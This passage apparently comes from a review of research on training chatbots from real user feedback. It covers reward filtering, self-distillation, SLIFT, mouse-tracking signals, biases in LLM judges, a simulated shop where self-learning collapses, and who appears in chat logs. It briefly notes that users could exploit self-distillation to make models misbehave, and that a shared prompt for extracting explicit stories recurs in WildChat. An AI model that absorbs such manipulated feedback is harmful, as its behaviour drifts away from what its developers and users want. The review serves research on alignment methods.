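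Filtering had a much larger effect than anything else they varied. They discarded a rewrite if the reward model scored it below the original, then filtered again for overall quality. With both filters, user-guided rewrites gained 23.4 points on the test with held-out users and 17.7 on the standard benchmarks. Without filtering, the gains were 2.5 and 3.3. Users sometimes give feedback that contradicts their own request or would make the answer worse, and the reconstructed conversations probably added more bad pairs.

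The filter relies on Athene, a conventional reward model trained on preference pairs. Most of the gain therefore depended on using the older kind of preference data to choose which user feedback to trust. The feedback still had value, since the filter needed something to select from, but this dependence weakens any claim that training on user conversations avoids the biases of the usual data.

Jin and colleagues also tested feedback on mathematics. They took 10,000 wrong solutions from a dataset in which people had marked the faulty steps, and wrote messages from imaginary users such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". Training on rewrites that responded to these messages raised Llama's average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. Feedback that only locates an error can apparently be useful. But annotators found these errors by working through the solutions,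 which ordinary users may not be able to do.

### Learning in hindsight

In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) use the user's follow-up message to score each token of the original answer instead of writing a new one. Rewriting a whole answer changes many things that the user never mentioned.

They first record how likely the model was to produce each token given the conversation so far. Then they add the user's next message to the prompt, with an instruction to use it as a guide, and compute the probabilities of the same tokens again. A token's advantage is the logarithm of the ratio between the two:

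$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Here x is the conversation, y_i is the answer's i-th token, y_{<i} is the answer's earlier tokens, and o is the user's next message. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The method is called self-distillation because the model learns from its own predictions, made with the user's next message available.

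Suppose the traveller's answer began with "Norway", and the model had given that word a probability of 0.6. Adding the complaint to the model's input makes a list more likely, and the probability of "Norway" falls to 0.1. The advantage is log(0.1/0.6), or −1.79, so training strongly discourages that opening. A word whose probability doubled would get +0.69, and one whose probability stayed the same would get 0. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' example, a user wants a YES or NO and gets "YES, water is wet." When the user objects, the method penalises the words after "YES".

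The instruction to use the message as a guide matters because a complaint about a long answer also suggests that the answer was long. A model that used the complaint only to infer what the answer had probably been would raise the probability of the words the user objected to. The method depends on the model being skilled enough to read the complaint as advice.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on about 50,000 exchanges from 14,000 WildFeedback conversations, without using the labels or GPT-4o's rewritten answers. The table shows each score before and after training.

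| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | IFEval (following instructions) | Arena-Hard 2, hard prompts | Arena-Hard 2, creative writing | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | **9.0 → 7.8** | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B, after supervised fine-tuning | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
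| Olmo 3 7B, after DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

Most of the gains are small. Qwen3-4B, the smallest model, had both the largest gain and the clearest loss, falling from 9.0 to 7.8 on a test of 500 hard mathematical and coding prompts. The loss amounts to about six prompts and could be partly chance. Kleine Buening and colleagues think weaker models read the follow-ups less reliably.

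Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on WildFeedback's original answers lowered its AlpacaEval 2 score from 37.9 to 18.9, so the gains didn't come from imitating those answers. The quality of the conversations mattered. With a random sample of WildChat in place of WildFeedback, Qwen3-8B gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 instead of 2.6, and lost 0.6 points on hard prompts instead of gaining 1.5.

Unrelated messages do little harm to self-distillation. If a user gets an email draft and then asks for 27 × 4, the new question has almost no effect on the probabilities of the words in the email, so the model learns almost nothing from it. In the unrelated examples that Kleine Buening and colleagues inspected, the advantages were close to zero, though sometimes slightly positive. Most of the other methods need a classifier to remove such messages first. But self-distillation doesn't distinguish a helpful correction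 from a user's attempt to make the model misbehave, and Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that people could exploit this.

The method can also adapt a model to one person. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, Qwen3-4B beat its original version more than 85% of the time, and after 200 exchanges more than 95%. When the researchers reversed the user's tastes, the model soon adapted. Qwen3-8B both simulated the user and judged the answers, so these figures would probably be lower with a real person. *UPSHIFT* (2026) personalises answers using one user's past follow-up messages, without changing the model's weights. It assumes that users who give feedback like the next answer better, on average.

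### Which parts of a message to learn from

The traveller's message contains two kinds of complaint. The complaint about the list applies to anyone who asks for one, but the complaint about January applies only to people travelling then. Self-distillation learns from both together, so it could teach a model to assume winter for other travellers too. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) separates the two with a method called SLIFT.

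A model first splits each message into its smallest parts and compares each part with the original request. A part is a "Fix" if every good answer to the request would have to satisfy it, and a "Spec" if it only narrows the choice among answers that are already good. Anything else, such as a new question or a vague remark, is a "Null" and contributes nothing to training. The list would be a Fix, and January would be a Spec.

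SLIFT then trains two small add-ons to the same model. One learns from the Fixes by self-distillation and changes how the model answers by default. The other learns from the Specs to read the finished answer and either keep it or have it revised to suit the request. In tests, this second add-on changed fewer than a fifth of the answers.

When Li and colleagues applied this to Peng and colleagues' WildChat data, Qwen3-8B classed 19% of the parts as Fixes, 43% as Specs and 38% as Nulls. By that count, most of what users write after an answer isn't a reason to change how a model treats everybody. A method that records only whether a message is positive or negative can't make this distinction, because it discards the part of the message needed to make it.

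They also compared several methods in the same setup, using training data in which a language model played the user. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO slightly lowered the average score on held-out tasks for both Qwen3-8B and a 14-billion-parameter Ministral model. Self-distillation on whole messages raised Qwen3-8B's score by 0.4 points and lowered Ministral's by 1.1, while SLIFT raised them by 6.7 and 3.4. The researchers were testing their own method and had to construct the preference pairs for DPO themselves, so another team might have got better results from the alternatives.

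The gains were smaller with real users' messages from WildChat. Ministral improved by 3.8 points on IFEval and 2.5 on AlpacaEval 2. Part of the reason may be the quality of the feedback. Li and colleagues had a language model check whether the first feedback on each task was relevant, identified a problem, was specific and could be acted on. Simulated feedback met all four conditions in 97.0% of tasks, and real feedback in 50.4%. After they matched the two sets by type of task, the figures were 96.7% and 54.0%. Results from simulated users, including the personalisation results for self-distillation, therefore probably overstate how well these methods work.

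### What the mouse shows

Search engines and shopping sites learn a lot from what people click, but a chatbot's answer often gives users nothing to click on. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez et al., 2026) tests two other signals, how people move the mouse and where they look.

The researchers hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, and kept data from 59 of them. Each worker chose a topic, asked at least three questions about it and rated the answers. In 695 cases, the worker saw answers from two models side by side and chose one. Ten times a second, the website recorded the mouse position and a webcam-based estimate of where the worker was looking.

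The researchers then tried to predict each choice. Models given only the text were right about 55% of the time, little better than guessing, partly because the answers were all fairly good. A random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees, reached 64% when it also used features such as how long a worker spent on each answer and how far down they read. Accuracy fell to 63% without the eye data and 61% without the mouse data. People have to scroll through long answers, so the mouse roughly follows their reading. With short answers, the eye data was more useful.

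The 64% is probably too high because Chang and colleagues picked the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the cases they later tested the predictions on. Without that selection, the random forest was right 61% of the time, about six rather than nine points better than the text alone.

Chang and colleagues then used the predicted choices to train eight small models with a version of DPO, and had GPT-4.1-mini score the answers out of ten. Training on predictions from the text alone improved the average score by 0.12 points over supervised fine-tuning. The gain was 0.35 when the predictions used text and mouse data, but 0.19 when they used eye data as well, although that combination had predicted the workers' choices best. Training on the workers' actual choices gave a gain of 0.11, but Chang and colleagues trained on these differently because they came without a measure of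 confidence. In a small check with people, on 30 prompts and one model, training with both mouse and eye data also improved the answers.

These workers had more reason to read carefully than ordinary users do, because the site required them to spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation and rate every answer before asking another question. Most chatbot users see one answer at a time, and may copy the part they need or glance at the first line and leave. Nearly half of the recorded tasks did use a single answer, but the predictions for those tasks were based on only 248 cases and were right 63% of the time. Twenty-seven workers completed 80% of all the tasks, so the patterns may also reflect the habits of a few people.

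The random forest also needs mouse data from somebody reading an answer, so it can't score one that no user has seen, whereas WildReward can. To train on new answers, a developer would have to show them to people first and track how they read them. Chang and colleagues warn that companies might do this without asking.

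## Is user feedback too noisy to learn from, or do the tests miss its value?

Training on user feedback usually improves a model, but often not much more than training on similar data without the feedback. Liu and colleagues concluded in 2025 that feedback in real conversations is a noisy signal, and that using what users say doesn't reliably help. Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied in September 2026 that the feedback is valuable, but that the LLM judges used to measure it often fail to detect its value. If the reply is right, some of the small gains reported for WildFeedback and later methods are underestimates.

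### Rewriting answers with and without the complaint

Liu and colleagues took 1,000 criticised answers from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 1,000 from WildChat, and had GPT-4o-mini write two replacements for each. It wrote one from the user's request alone and the other from the request, the criticised answer and the complaint. An open reward model built on Llama 3 then compared the answers, either with the complaint in its input or with the original request alone. The table shows how often it preferred the first answer in each comparison.

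| Comparison | LMSYS, complaint shown (%) | LMSYS, complaint hidden (%) | WildChat, complaint shown (%) | WildChat, complaint hidden (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New answer from the request alone, against the original | 81 | 86 | 89 | 90 |
| New answer using the complaint, against the original | 89 | 61 | 84 | 46 |
| New answer using the complaint, against new answer from the request alone | 48 | 19 | 44 | 9 |
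| The chatbot's own next answer, against the one the user criticised | 58 | 25 | 74 | 29 |

Most of the improvement came from using a better model, since GPT-4o-mini beat the original answer at least 81% of the time without knowing what the user had disliked. The complaints did change what it wrote, and answers that used them scored much better when the reward model could see the complaint too. But even then, the reward model preferred them to answers written without the complaint slightly less than half the time.

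The very low figures with the complaint hidden aren't surprising. If the traveller to Norway mentions January only in the complaint, a list full of winter clothes looks like an odd assumption based on the request alone. The 48% and 44% are harder to explain this way, because in those comparisons the reward model's input included the mention of January. The request-only answers were also at a disadvantage, since GPT-4o-mini wrote them without seeing the rest of the conversation.

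### Training on the rewritten answers

Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 of these answers at a time. As a control, they trained on GPT-4o-mini's answers to requests from random conversations. They also tried KTO, a training method that uses whether users praised or complained, but not what they said. GPT-4 scored the results on MT-Bench and on 500 WildBench questions, where scores can be negative. The table shows the results with WildChat data. Scores for the fine-tuned models are averages over five runs.

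| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Original answers, with KTO | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| Random conversations, request-only answers | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Criticised conversations, request-only answers | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Criticised conversations, answers using the complaint | **6.86** | **6.32** | 23.4 | 31.8 |

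Using the complaint gave the best results on MT-Bench but lowered scores on WildBench, where Vicuna fell below its untrained score and Mistral scored 24 points lower than with random data. With LMSYS data, the WildBench losses were smaller (4.4 points for Vicuna and 7.6 for Mistral), and only Vicuna improved on MT-Bench.

Liu and colleagues also asked whether criticised conversations might be useful simply for showing where a model fails, even if the complaint itself is ignored. They report that this helped on MT-Bench in three of four settings, but their figures show gains in only two. Vicuna improved with both logs and Mistral got worse with both. On WildBench, random conversations did better in all four settings, though only one of the differences was too large to be easily explained by chance.

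The paper offers two hypotheses for the different results on the two benchmarks. The first is that data aimed at a model's failures may improve its answers to MT-Bench's easy questions but not to WildBench's harder ones. The second is that WildBench's requests, which average about 500 tokens against 92 for MT-Bench, state more clearly what the user wants. Training on complaints teaches a model to guess at wishes the user hasn't expressed, which could make it follow a detailed request less closely.

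Difficulty could explain why the gains disappear on WildBench, but not why Vicuna did worse there after training than before. The second hypothesis explains both. It also fits the weakness in WildFeedback's training pairs, which can reward a lucky guess about something the user mentioned only later.

Training on user feedback still did worse under different judging instructions. When GPT-4 used WildBench's instructions, Vicuna scored 4.6 after training on random conversations and 0.1 after training on answers that used the user's complaint. However, both sets of instructions rely on an LLM judge's opinion, which Don-Yehiya and colleagues think is the problem.

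### Answers with known faults

To test judges on cases where the right verdict is known, Don-Yehiya and colleagues took answers that OpenAI's o3 had written to 500 hard technical requests and had Gemini 3 Flash introduce errors. It reversed cause and effect, removed a crucial detail, swapped one name or number for another, or inverted the logic. In one example, a database command meant to delete only inactive accounts loses its condition, so it deletes every account. People checked 64 of the altered answers and agreed that 92% were wrong.

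Gemini 3 Flash also wrote a short, casual user complaint about each fault. Gemini 3 Flash, a large model, and Qwen3-8B, a small one, then each revised the damaged answers, once with the complaint and once without. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, read the complaint and judged whether each revision had fixed the fault.

For real feedback, the researchers extracted complaints from public conversation datasets. They used a model to select only complaints that would improve the answer for anyone asking the same question. This excluded about half, and they used 1,000 of the rest. The table shows how often the revisions fixed the problem.

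| Reviser and data | Without the complaint (%) | With the complaint (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Large model, damaged answers | 86.3 | 95.6 |
| Small model, damaged answers | 49.2 | 80.8 |
| Large model, real conversations | 70 | 89 |
| Small model, real conversations | 26 | 53 |

(For the small model on damaged answers, the paper's text gives 42.7% and 77.9% instead, but the gain is similar.)

Even vague complaints helped. When the complaint named the problem but not the solution, the share of damaged answers that the small model fixed was about 17 percentage points higher than with no complaint. When the complaint only said that something was wrong, the gain was about 10 points. For the large model, which found most of the faults by itself, the gains were 6 and 3 points.

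Don-Yehiya and colleagues then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which of the two revisions was better overall, this time without showing it the complaint. On the real conversations, it preferred the large model's revision without feedback 55% of the time and the one with feedback 33% of the time, and the rest were ties. This is much the same result as Liu and colleagues got, so the two groups disagree mainly about how to interpret it.

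To settle that, they looked only at cases where the revision with feedback had fixed the problem and the other revision hadn't. Gemini 3.1 Pro should have preferred the fixed answer every time. It did so in 34% of the 215 real cases from the large model and 54% of the 274 from the small model. On the damaged answers, it did so 55% of the time for the large model and 81% for the small one.

### Why a judge might miss a correction

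Gemini 3.1 Pro could recognise these faults. It chose o3's original answers over the damaged versions, which differed only in the inserted fault, 97% to 99% of the time. It went wrong when the answers being compared also differed in other ways.

A model that revises an answer without knowing what is wrong tends to improve the tone, structure or formatting, while one that has read a complaint focuses more on the content. The judge must then weigh an obvious improvement in style against a small correction, which may be one word in a long technical answer. In one test, Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised an uncorrected answer a second time, either with the complaint or without it. The judge preferred the answer polished twice without the complaint 57% of the time, and the one revised with the complaint 29%. This fits the results of *Judging the Judges*, where four of five LLM judges strongly preferred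 Markdown formatting even when the content was identical.

Judges also seem to miss faults they couldn't have fixed themselves. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of Qwen3-8B's revisions. It chose the corrected answer 88% of the time when it had been able to fix the same fault with or without the user's complaint, and 72% when it had needed the complaint. They suggest that feedback contains information the model lacks, so a model couldn't learn it by imitating other models or its own best answers. But in a smaller test with gpt-oss-20b as the reviser, the judge chose the corrected answer 95% of the time. How often a judge fails seems to depend heavily on which model did the revising.

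*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) also describes interviews with 21 computer scientists who judged a tool's answers to their own questions. The tool writes research reports tailored to the reader, and they liked 73% of what it produced. More than ten automatic measures, run before the interviews, had caught none of the nine most common complaints. Four LLM judges then tried to predict which outputs the scientists had liked, using the same background material and some worked examples. None did better than always guessing the more common answer. Because the tool was meant to suit individuals, the result is stronger evidence about taste than about factual corrections, but taste accounts for a good share of real feedback.

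### What the reply leaves open

On real data, the reply depends on Gemini 3.1 Pro's decisions about which problems the revisions had fixed. When people checked 63 of those decisions, Cohen's kappa was only 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the damaged answers. (Kappa tends to be low when nearly all the verdicts are the same, as they may be here, so raw agreement could be better than it suggests.)

Random mistakes probably don't explain the result, because they would also produce many cases in which only the revision written *without* the complaint seemed to fix the problem. The published rates imply only about 25 such cases among the large model's 1,000, and almost none for the small model. A consistent mistake is more worrying. The judge of whether a problem was fixed reads the complaint, so it may credit any answer that visibly follows it, even when the user was wrong. In those cases, the judge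 that couldn't see the complaint may sometimes have made the better choice.

The reply also doesn't explain why the reward model in the 2025 experiment showed no preference even when its input included the complaint. That reward model is older and may favour polished answers, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't test it. They also didn't repeat the comparison with the complaint in the judge's instructions, which would have been a simple way to connect the two studies.

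Another gap is that they revised answers but trained no model. They expect their findings to hold for training, but training is harder because a model revising an answer can see the user's complaint about it, while a trained model has to answer new requests from people who haven't complained yet.

Changing an answer to suit one user can also make it worse for others. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried to avoid this by removing personal requests, such as a user's later request that a pasta recipe be vegan. A human annotator agreed with 86% of the model's decisions about which feedback to keep. But the annotators who checked the revised answers said they couldn't rule out that fixing one problem had introduced another, because the answers were long and the subjects varied.

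### Tests that don't need a judge

If biased judges were the whole explanation, training on feedback should look better on tests that don't use them. Li, Pan and colleagues, who developed the SLIFT method, trained Qwen3-8B and the 14-billion-parameter Ministral 3 on 15,000 reactions from WildChat that Peng and colleagues had labelled. Two of their tests don't use an LLM judge. IFEval uses a program to check whether an answer obeys instructions such as a length limit, and MMLU-Pro consists of multiple-choice questions. The table shows results on both alongside AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled score, which uses an LLM judge.

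| Training method | Qwen3, IFEval | Qwen3, MMLU-Pro | Qwen3, AlpacaEval 2 | Ministral, IFEval | Ministral, MMLU-Pro | Ministral, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6 | 62.3 | 44.5 | 65.9 | 52.3 | 63.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 81.8 | 61.7 | 43.4 | 64.7 | 51.6 | 62.5 |
| DPO | 82.0 | 61.9 | 43.8 | 65.0 | 51.8 | 62.9 |
| Self-distillation on whole messages | 79.8 | 60.5 | 41.8 | 63.5 | 50.5 | 60.8 |
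| SLIFT | **86.4** | 62.2 | **47.7** | **69.7** | 52.2 | **66.4** |

The three methods that learn from each message as a whole lowered every score, whether or not a judge was involved. So part of the problem must be the feedback or how these methods use it. SLIFT, which separates corrections from optional wishes and ignores the rest, learned from the same 15,000 reactions and raised the scores for following instructions. This is evidence that the feedback is not too noisy to use.

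The result for self-distillation contradicts that of Kleine Buening and colleagues, who developed the method. They found that it raised Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval 2 score by 2.6 points and its IFEval score by 1.1, while Li and colleagues found losses of about 2.7 on both. The original experiment used different data, from conversations that WildFeedback had selected for clear reactions. The training set-ups may also have differed, and Li and colleagues were testing self-distillation as a rival to their own method. Nobody has yet run both methods on both datasets.

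Li and colleagues also removed parts of SLIFT one at a time, and one of these experiments may help explain why complaints hurt Liu and colleagues' models on detailed requests. Li's team trained the model's default behaviour on optional wishes as well as corrections. Qwen3-8B then scored 82.9 on IFEval and 44.6 on AlpacaEval 2, almost the same as with no training. So learning one user's optional wishes as a general rule cancelled nearly all the benefit of the corrections.

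In the other, they removed the training examples that teach SLIFT's second add-on to leave a good answer alone. IFEval scores fell to 72.2 for Qwen3-8B and 57.6 for Ministral, about 10 and 8 points below the untrained models. Without those examples, the add-on probably made unrequested refinements that broke instructions the first answer had followed. This is very close to the second hypothesis for the WildBench losses, that models trained on users' unstated preferences stop following explicit instructions. It isn't a direct test, because Li and colleagues didn't run WildBench or use Liu and colleagues' rewritten answers.

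They also measured sources of noise in users' first reactions in the WildChat data. Of these reactions, 73% were about the answer, 64% were relevant and informative about what was wrong, and 55% were relevant and specific. Another language model, Qwen3.7-Max, labeled the reactions. It also agreed with 83% to 85% of SLIFT's decisions about what was a correction, an optional wish or neither. Nobody reports having people check either set of labels.

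### When a few misread reactions ruin a model

Noise does more harm when a model keeps learning from its own conversations, because one bad lesson affects the answers it learns from next. Kongsilp's simulated web shop shows how quickly this can happen. A program scores each purchase from 0 to 100 by how well the product matches the request, so biased judges can't affect the result.

Before training, the small shopping assistant averaged about 13 points, mostly because it rarely completed a purchase. When it trained each night only on attempts that had succeeded, it reached 62 within a week and stayed there. When it instead judged its own attempts, using the customer's words as a guide, it peaked at 52 around the sixth day and fell back to its starting score by the fourteenth. After a year it averaged 5. Changing how the training stored new lessons didn't prevent the decline.

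Kongsilp also tested an error-free feedback reader. It accepted an attempt only when the customer clearly praised it, and in this version of the shop customers praised only perfect purchases. The assistant got at most seven lessons in two weeks, all correct. Three of the five runs reached scores between 54 and 61, while the other two stayed close to their starting scores. Even a little correct feedback was valuable, but some runs didn't get enough of it.

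The separate models that read customers' reactions were less reliable, and the first night mattered most. Of the 20 runs that used one, seven learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those seven finished with scores of 3 or less. Only one of the other thirteen finished below 28, and it never learned from anything. All the runs began at about the same level, so this comparison is better evidence that bad lessons lower final scores than the correlation of −0.81 between the two. That correlation is partly circular, because an assistant that has already collapsed can only produce more failures to learn from.

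The version that first checked for a clear verdict misclassified 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups as successes, down from 15.8% in the previous version. But it accepted only about two lessons a day, compared with 20 for the assistant that learned from true outcomes. The four runs that avoided collapse scored 53 to 60 after two weeks but 9 to 22 after two months, even though at least 90% of their lessons were correct. Kongsilp doesn't know why their scores fell, and proposes limiting the assistant that sees true outcomes to two lessons a day to test whether having too few lessons caused the decline.

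Nearly everything the assistant learned or forgot in the shop was how to complete a purchase, so the results may not carry over to subtler skills. In a separate customer-service test with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, learning from customers' reactions reduced the share of tasks completed from 23% to 4%. Learning only from true successes also reduced the share, to 13%. About three quarters of those successes came from airline bookings, which the model already handled best, and the model got worse at the retail and telephone tasks. So a model can get worse even when it learns only from true successes, if most of them come from one kind of request.

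## Whose preferences do user conversations record?

Even a developer who interpreted every reaction correctly would learn only from people who used the chatbot and commented on its answers. In the public logs, most of these people were visitors to two free websites in 2023 and 2024, and those who wrote back with praise or complaints may not be typical even of those visitors. Training on more of their reactions improves a model but doesn't make the group more representative.

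### Visitors to two free websites

For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) put two chatbots, one running on GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other on GPT-4, on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Visitors needed no account, but they had to agree twice to the publication of their messages before chatting, so the dataset excludes anyone unwilling to share a transcript. GPT-3.5 Turbo supplied 76% of the conversations, partly because the GPT-4 version closed from July to October 2023 when the budget ran short.

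Zhao and colleagues never asked users about themselves. They believe most users had some connection to IT because of where people could find the site, and they think links on Reddit brought in members of particular forums. The requests don't look especially technical. In a sample of 1,000 conversations, only 6.7% began with a coding request, while 61.9% fell into a broad category called "assisting or creative writing". That category probably includes requests for image prompts, since *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for browsing the logs, found a distinct cluster in WildChat of people asking for prompts for the image generator Midjourney. These requests don't rule out a connection to IT, because programmers may also use a free chatbot to write stories.

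By IP address, the United States accounts for 21.6% of the total, Russia for 15.6%, mainland China for 10.0% and Hong Kong for 4.6%. OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT in Russia, China or Hong Kong, which probably explains why they make up 30% of the total. None of the nine most common locations is in Africa, Latin America or South Asia, and the ninth, Canada, accounts for only 1.9%. English accounts for 53% of the exchanges, Chinese for 13% and Russian for 12%.

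The site's anonymity probably also attracted some people who, as Zhao and colleagues suspect, wanted to write things they would avoid on a service that required registration. At least one of two automatic detectors flagged 10.5% of user messages as toxic, and most of what OpenAI's detector flagged was sexual. One ready-made prompt for getting explicit stories out of the chatbot appeared 3,903 times but came from only 211 users, so a small group can supply a lot of the data on a subject.

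LMSYS-Chat-1M drew a different group of users. Zheng and colleagues say most were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. The team made comparing models into a game and published regular leaderboards to keep people coming back. Most of the questions were about coding and software. Two of the 20 topic clusters contained many requests built from the same template, possibly submitted in bulk by scripts.

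*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes these conversations as evaluation sessions, in which people probe and compare models. This weakens one of the best arguments for user feedback, that users know what they need and whether the answer helped. Someone who sends a chatbot a riddle to see whether it fails doesn't need the answer, so they are in much the same position as an annotator, though their complaint may still be correct.

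### How today's users differ

The best public description of ChatGPT's users is *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 working paper by OpenAI's economic research team and Harvard economist David Deming. By July 2025, about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT, and OpenAI reported 700 million weekly users. The table compares ChatGPT's users with the people in the two logs.

| | WildChat, first release | LMSYS-Chat-1M | ChatGPT, consumer plans |
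|---|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2023 to May 2024 | April to August 2023 | May 2024 to July 2025 |
| Users | About 205,000 IP addresses | About 210,000 IP addresses | 700 million a week |
| Programming | 6.7% of sampled conversations | Most questions | 4.2% of messages |

The programming figure for ChatGPT comes from Gizmodo's report on the paper. The three teams classified requests differently, but WildChat looks much closer to ordinary use than LMSYS-Chat-1M does.

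ChatGPT's users have changed more clearly than the subjects they discuss. Belshaw, in *Asking, Doing, or Expressing?*, quotes the paper's finding that about 80% of active users had typically masculine first names in the months after ChatGPT's launch, compared with 48% in June 2025. Adults under 26 now send nearly half of all adult messages. Use has grown faster in lower-income countries, and the share of messages unrelated to work has risen from 53% to more than 70%. Both logs began on sites for AI enthusiasts within six months of ChatGPT's launch, so their users were probably mostly men, but this can't be checked because neither site recorded gender or age.

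Even the ChatGPT study covered only logged-in adults on consumer plans and excluded business accounts, according to its summary, *What ChatGPT Users Want*. A company training on its own logs would have a similar gap, since businesses usually don't allow suppliers to train on their conversations, and some consumers opt out. About nine in ten adults hadn't adopted ChatGPT by July 2025. Some of them may have tried a chatbot and found it useless in their language or for their work. A developer who wanted to reach them would learn little from the logs of people who kept using chatbots.

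The logs also contain few conversations with recent models. The larger release, WildChat-4.8M, includes some, but its later part is the least reliable. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in daily conversations and new addresses, and uses only data from before September 2024 to avoid most of them. It also removed 3,099 addresses that had supplied 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of the release. The remaining addresses averaged 1.4 conversations each. One person can have several addresses, so the number of users is uncertain.

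Researchers narrow the group further. Peng and colleagues trained WildReward only on English and Chinese conversations, and Jin and colleagues used only English ones for RLHI, which learns from user-guided rewrites and personas. According to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), 478,498 of the 1,039,785 conversations in WildChat's first release are in English, so an English-only rule discards more than half of them. Jin and colleagues also dropped anyone with fewer than three conversations or more than 100, then used a language model to keep only users who gave meaningful feedback. They trained the rewriting version on data from 1,268 people. Neither method used conversations in Russian, although Russian speakers are one of the largest groups in WildChat.

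### Who speaks up

Even in conversations that continue past the first answer, some users are more likely to react than others, which can badly distort estimates of how people feel.

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 800 satisfy the user. One satisfied user in a hundred says so, while 17% of dissatisfied users complain. (These rates are invented. Peng and colleagues' similar figures of 1% and 17% are the shares of follow-up messages that were positive and negative, which isn't the same thing.)

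| | Satisfied | Dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 800 | 200 |
| Share of users who react | 1% | 17% |
| Reactions in the log | 8 | 34 |

The log contains 42 reactions, and 34 of them, or 81%, are negative. The true share of unsatisfactory answers is 20%.

A developer who knew the reaction rates could undo the distortion by dividing each count by its rate. Eight positive reactions divided by 0.01 gives 800 satisfied users, and 34 negative reactions divided by 0.17 gives 200 dissatisfied ones. But these estimates depend heavily on the rates. If the developer believed that 2% of satisfied users react, rather than 1%, the estimate would fall to 400 satisfied users, and a third of the answers would seem to have failed.

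A developer can't calculate these rates from the log, because it doesn't show which of the 958 silent users were happy. There are three unknowns (the share of good answers and the two reaction rates) but only two counts. A much worse chatbot that satisfied 400 users and disappointed 600 would also produce 8 positive reactions and 34 negative ones if 2% of the satisfied users and 5.7% of the disappointed ones reacted. The developer could survey a random sample of users, but many wouldn't reply, and those who did might be unusual in the same way as those who react without being asked. Annotators could instead judge a random sample of the silent conversations, but user feedback was meant to replace annotators.

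Shi and colleagues acknowledge this selection bias in WildFeedback. They say that users are more likely to give feedback when dissatisfied, so the dataset may overrepresent complaints, and they suggest collecting or simulating feedback from satisfied users. They are probably right about the bias, but their only evidence is that more conversations contained dissatisfaction than satisfaction, which could also mean that ChatGPT failed more often than it succeeded.

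For methods that train mainly on complaints, such as WildFeedback and DRIFT, who complains matters more than the ratio of complaints to praise. Suppose experienced users and beginners each received 500 of the 1,000 answers, and 100 in each group were unsatisfactory. If 30% of dissatisfied experienced users complain but only 4% of dissatisfied beginners do, the log contains 30 complaints from experienced users and 4 from beginners. The overall reaction rate among dissatisfied users is still 17%, but 88% of the complaints come from experienced users. A developer who corrected the totals perfectly would still train the model mostly on what experienced users dislike. The gap between the groups is invented, but it fits Sharma and colleagues' interviews, in which inexperienced users gave up especially often.

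### Estimating what silent users think

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, try to estimate reaction rates from the log itself. Their method, ImplicitRM, trains a reward model on actions such as copying an answer. It treats copying as evidence that the user liked the answer, but doesn't assume that a user who didn't copy the answer disliked it. Every answer belongs to one of four groups.

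| | User inclined to act | User not inclined to act |
|---|---|---|
| Liked the answer | Copies it | Doesn't copy it |
| Disliked the answer | Doesn't copy it | Doesn't copy it |

Only the top-left group is visible in the log, because the other three leave the same lack of a copy. ImplicitRM therefore trains two small networks on top of a language model. One estimates p, the probability that a user likes an answer, and the other estimates t, the probability that the user is inclined to copy. The chance of a copy is p × t. When there is no copy, the probability that the user liked the answer anyway is

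$$\frac{p(1-t)}{1-pt}$$

Suppose the model estimates an 80% chance that a user likes an answer, and the user doesn't copy it. If it answers a factual question, and people copy 95% of the factual answers they like, the estimate falls to 17%. If it's a reply in a casual chat, where people copy only 5% of the replies they like, the estimate falls only to 79%. ImplicitRM uses these probabilities in place of labels, updates both networks, recalculates the probabilities, and repeats.

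Wang and colleagues prove that this training objective is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the one they would get if they knew what every user thought. The proof requires correct estimates of the probabilities for the four groups, and getting these is the main difficulty. The copy rate gives only the product p × t. If users copy a certain kind of answer 8% of the time, perhaps 80% of them like it and a tenth of those copy it, or perhaps 10% like it and 80% of those copy it. The formulas treat p and t the same way, so swapping them would fit the log equally well.

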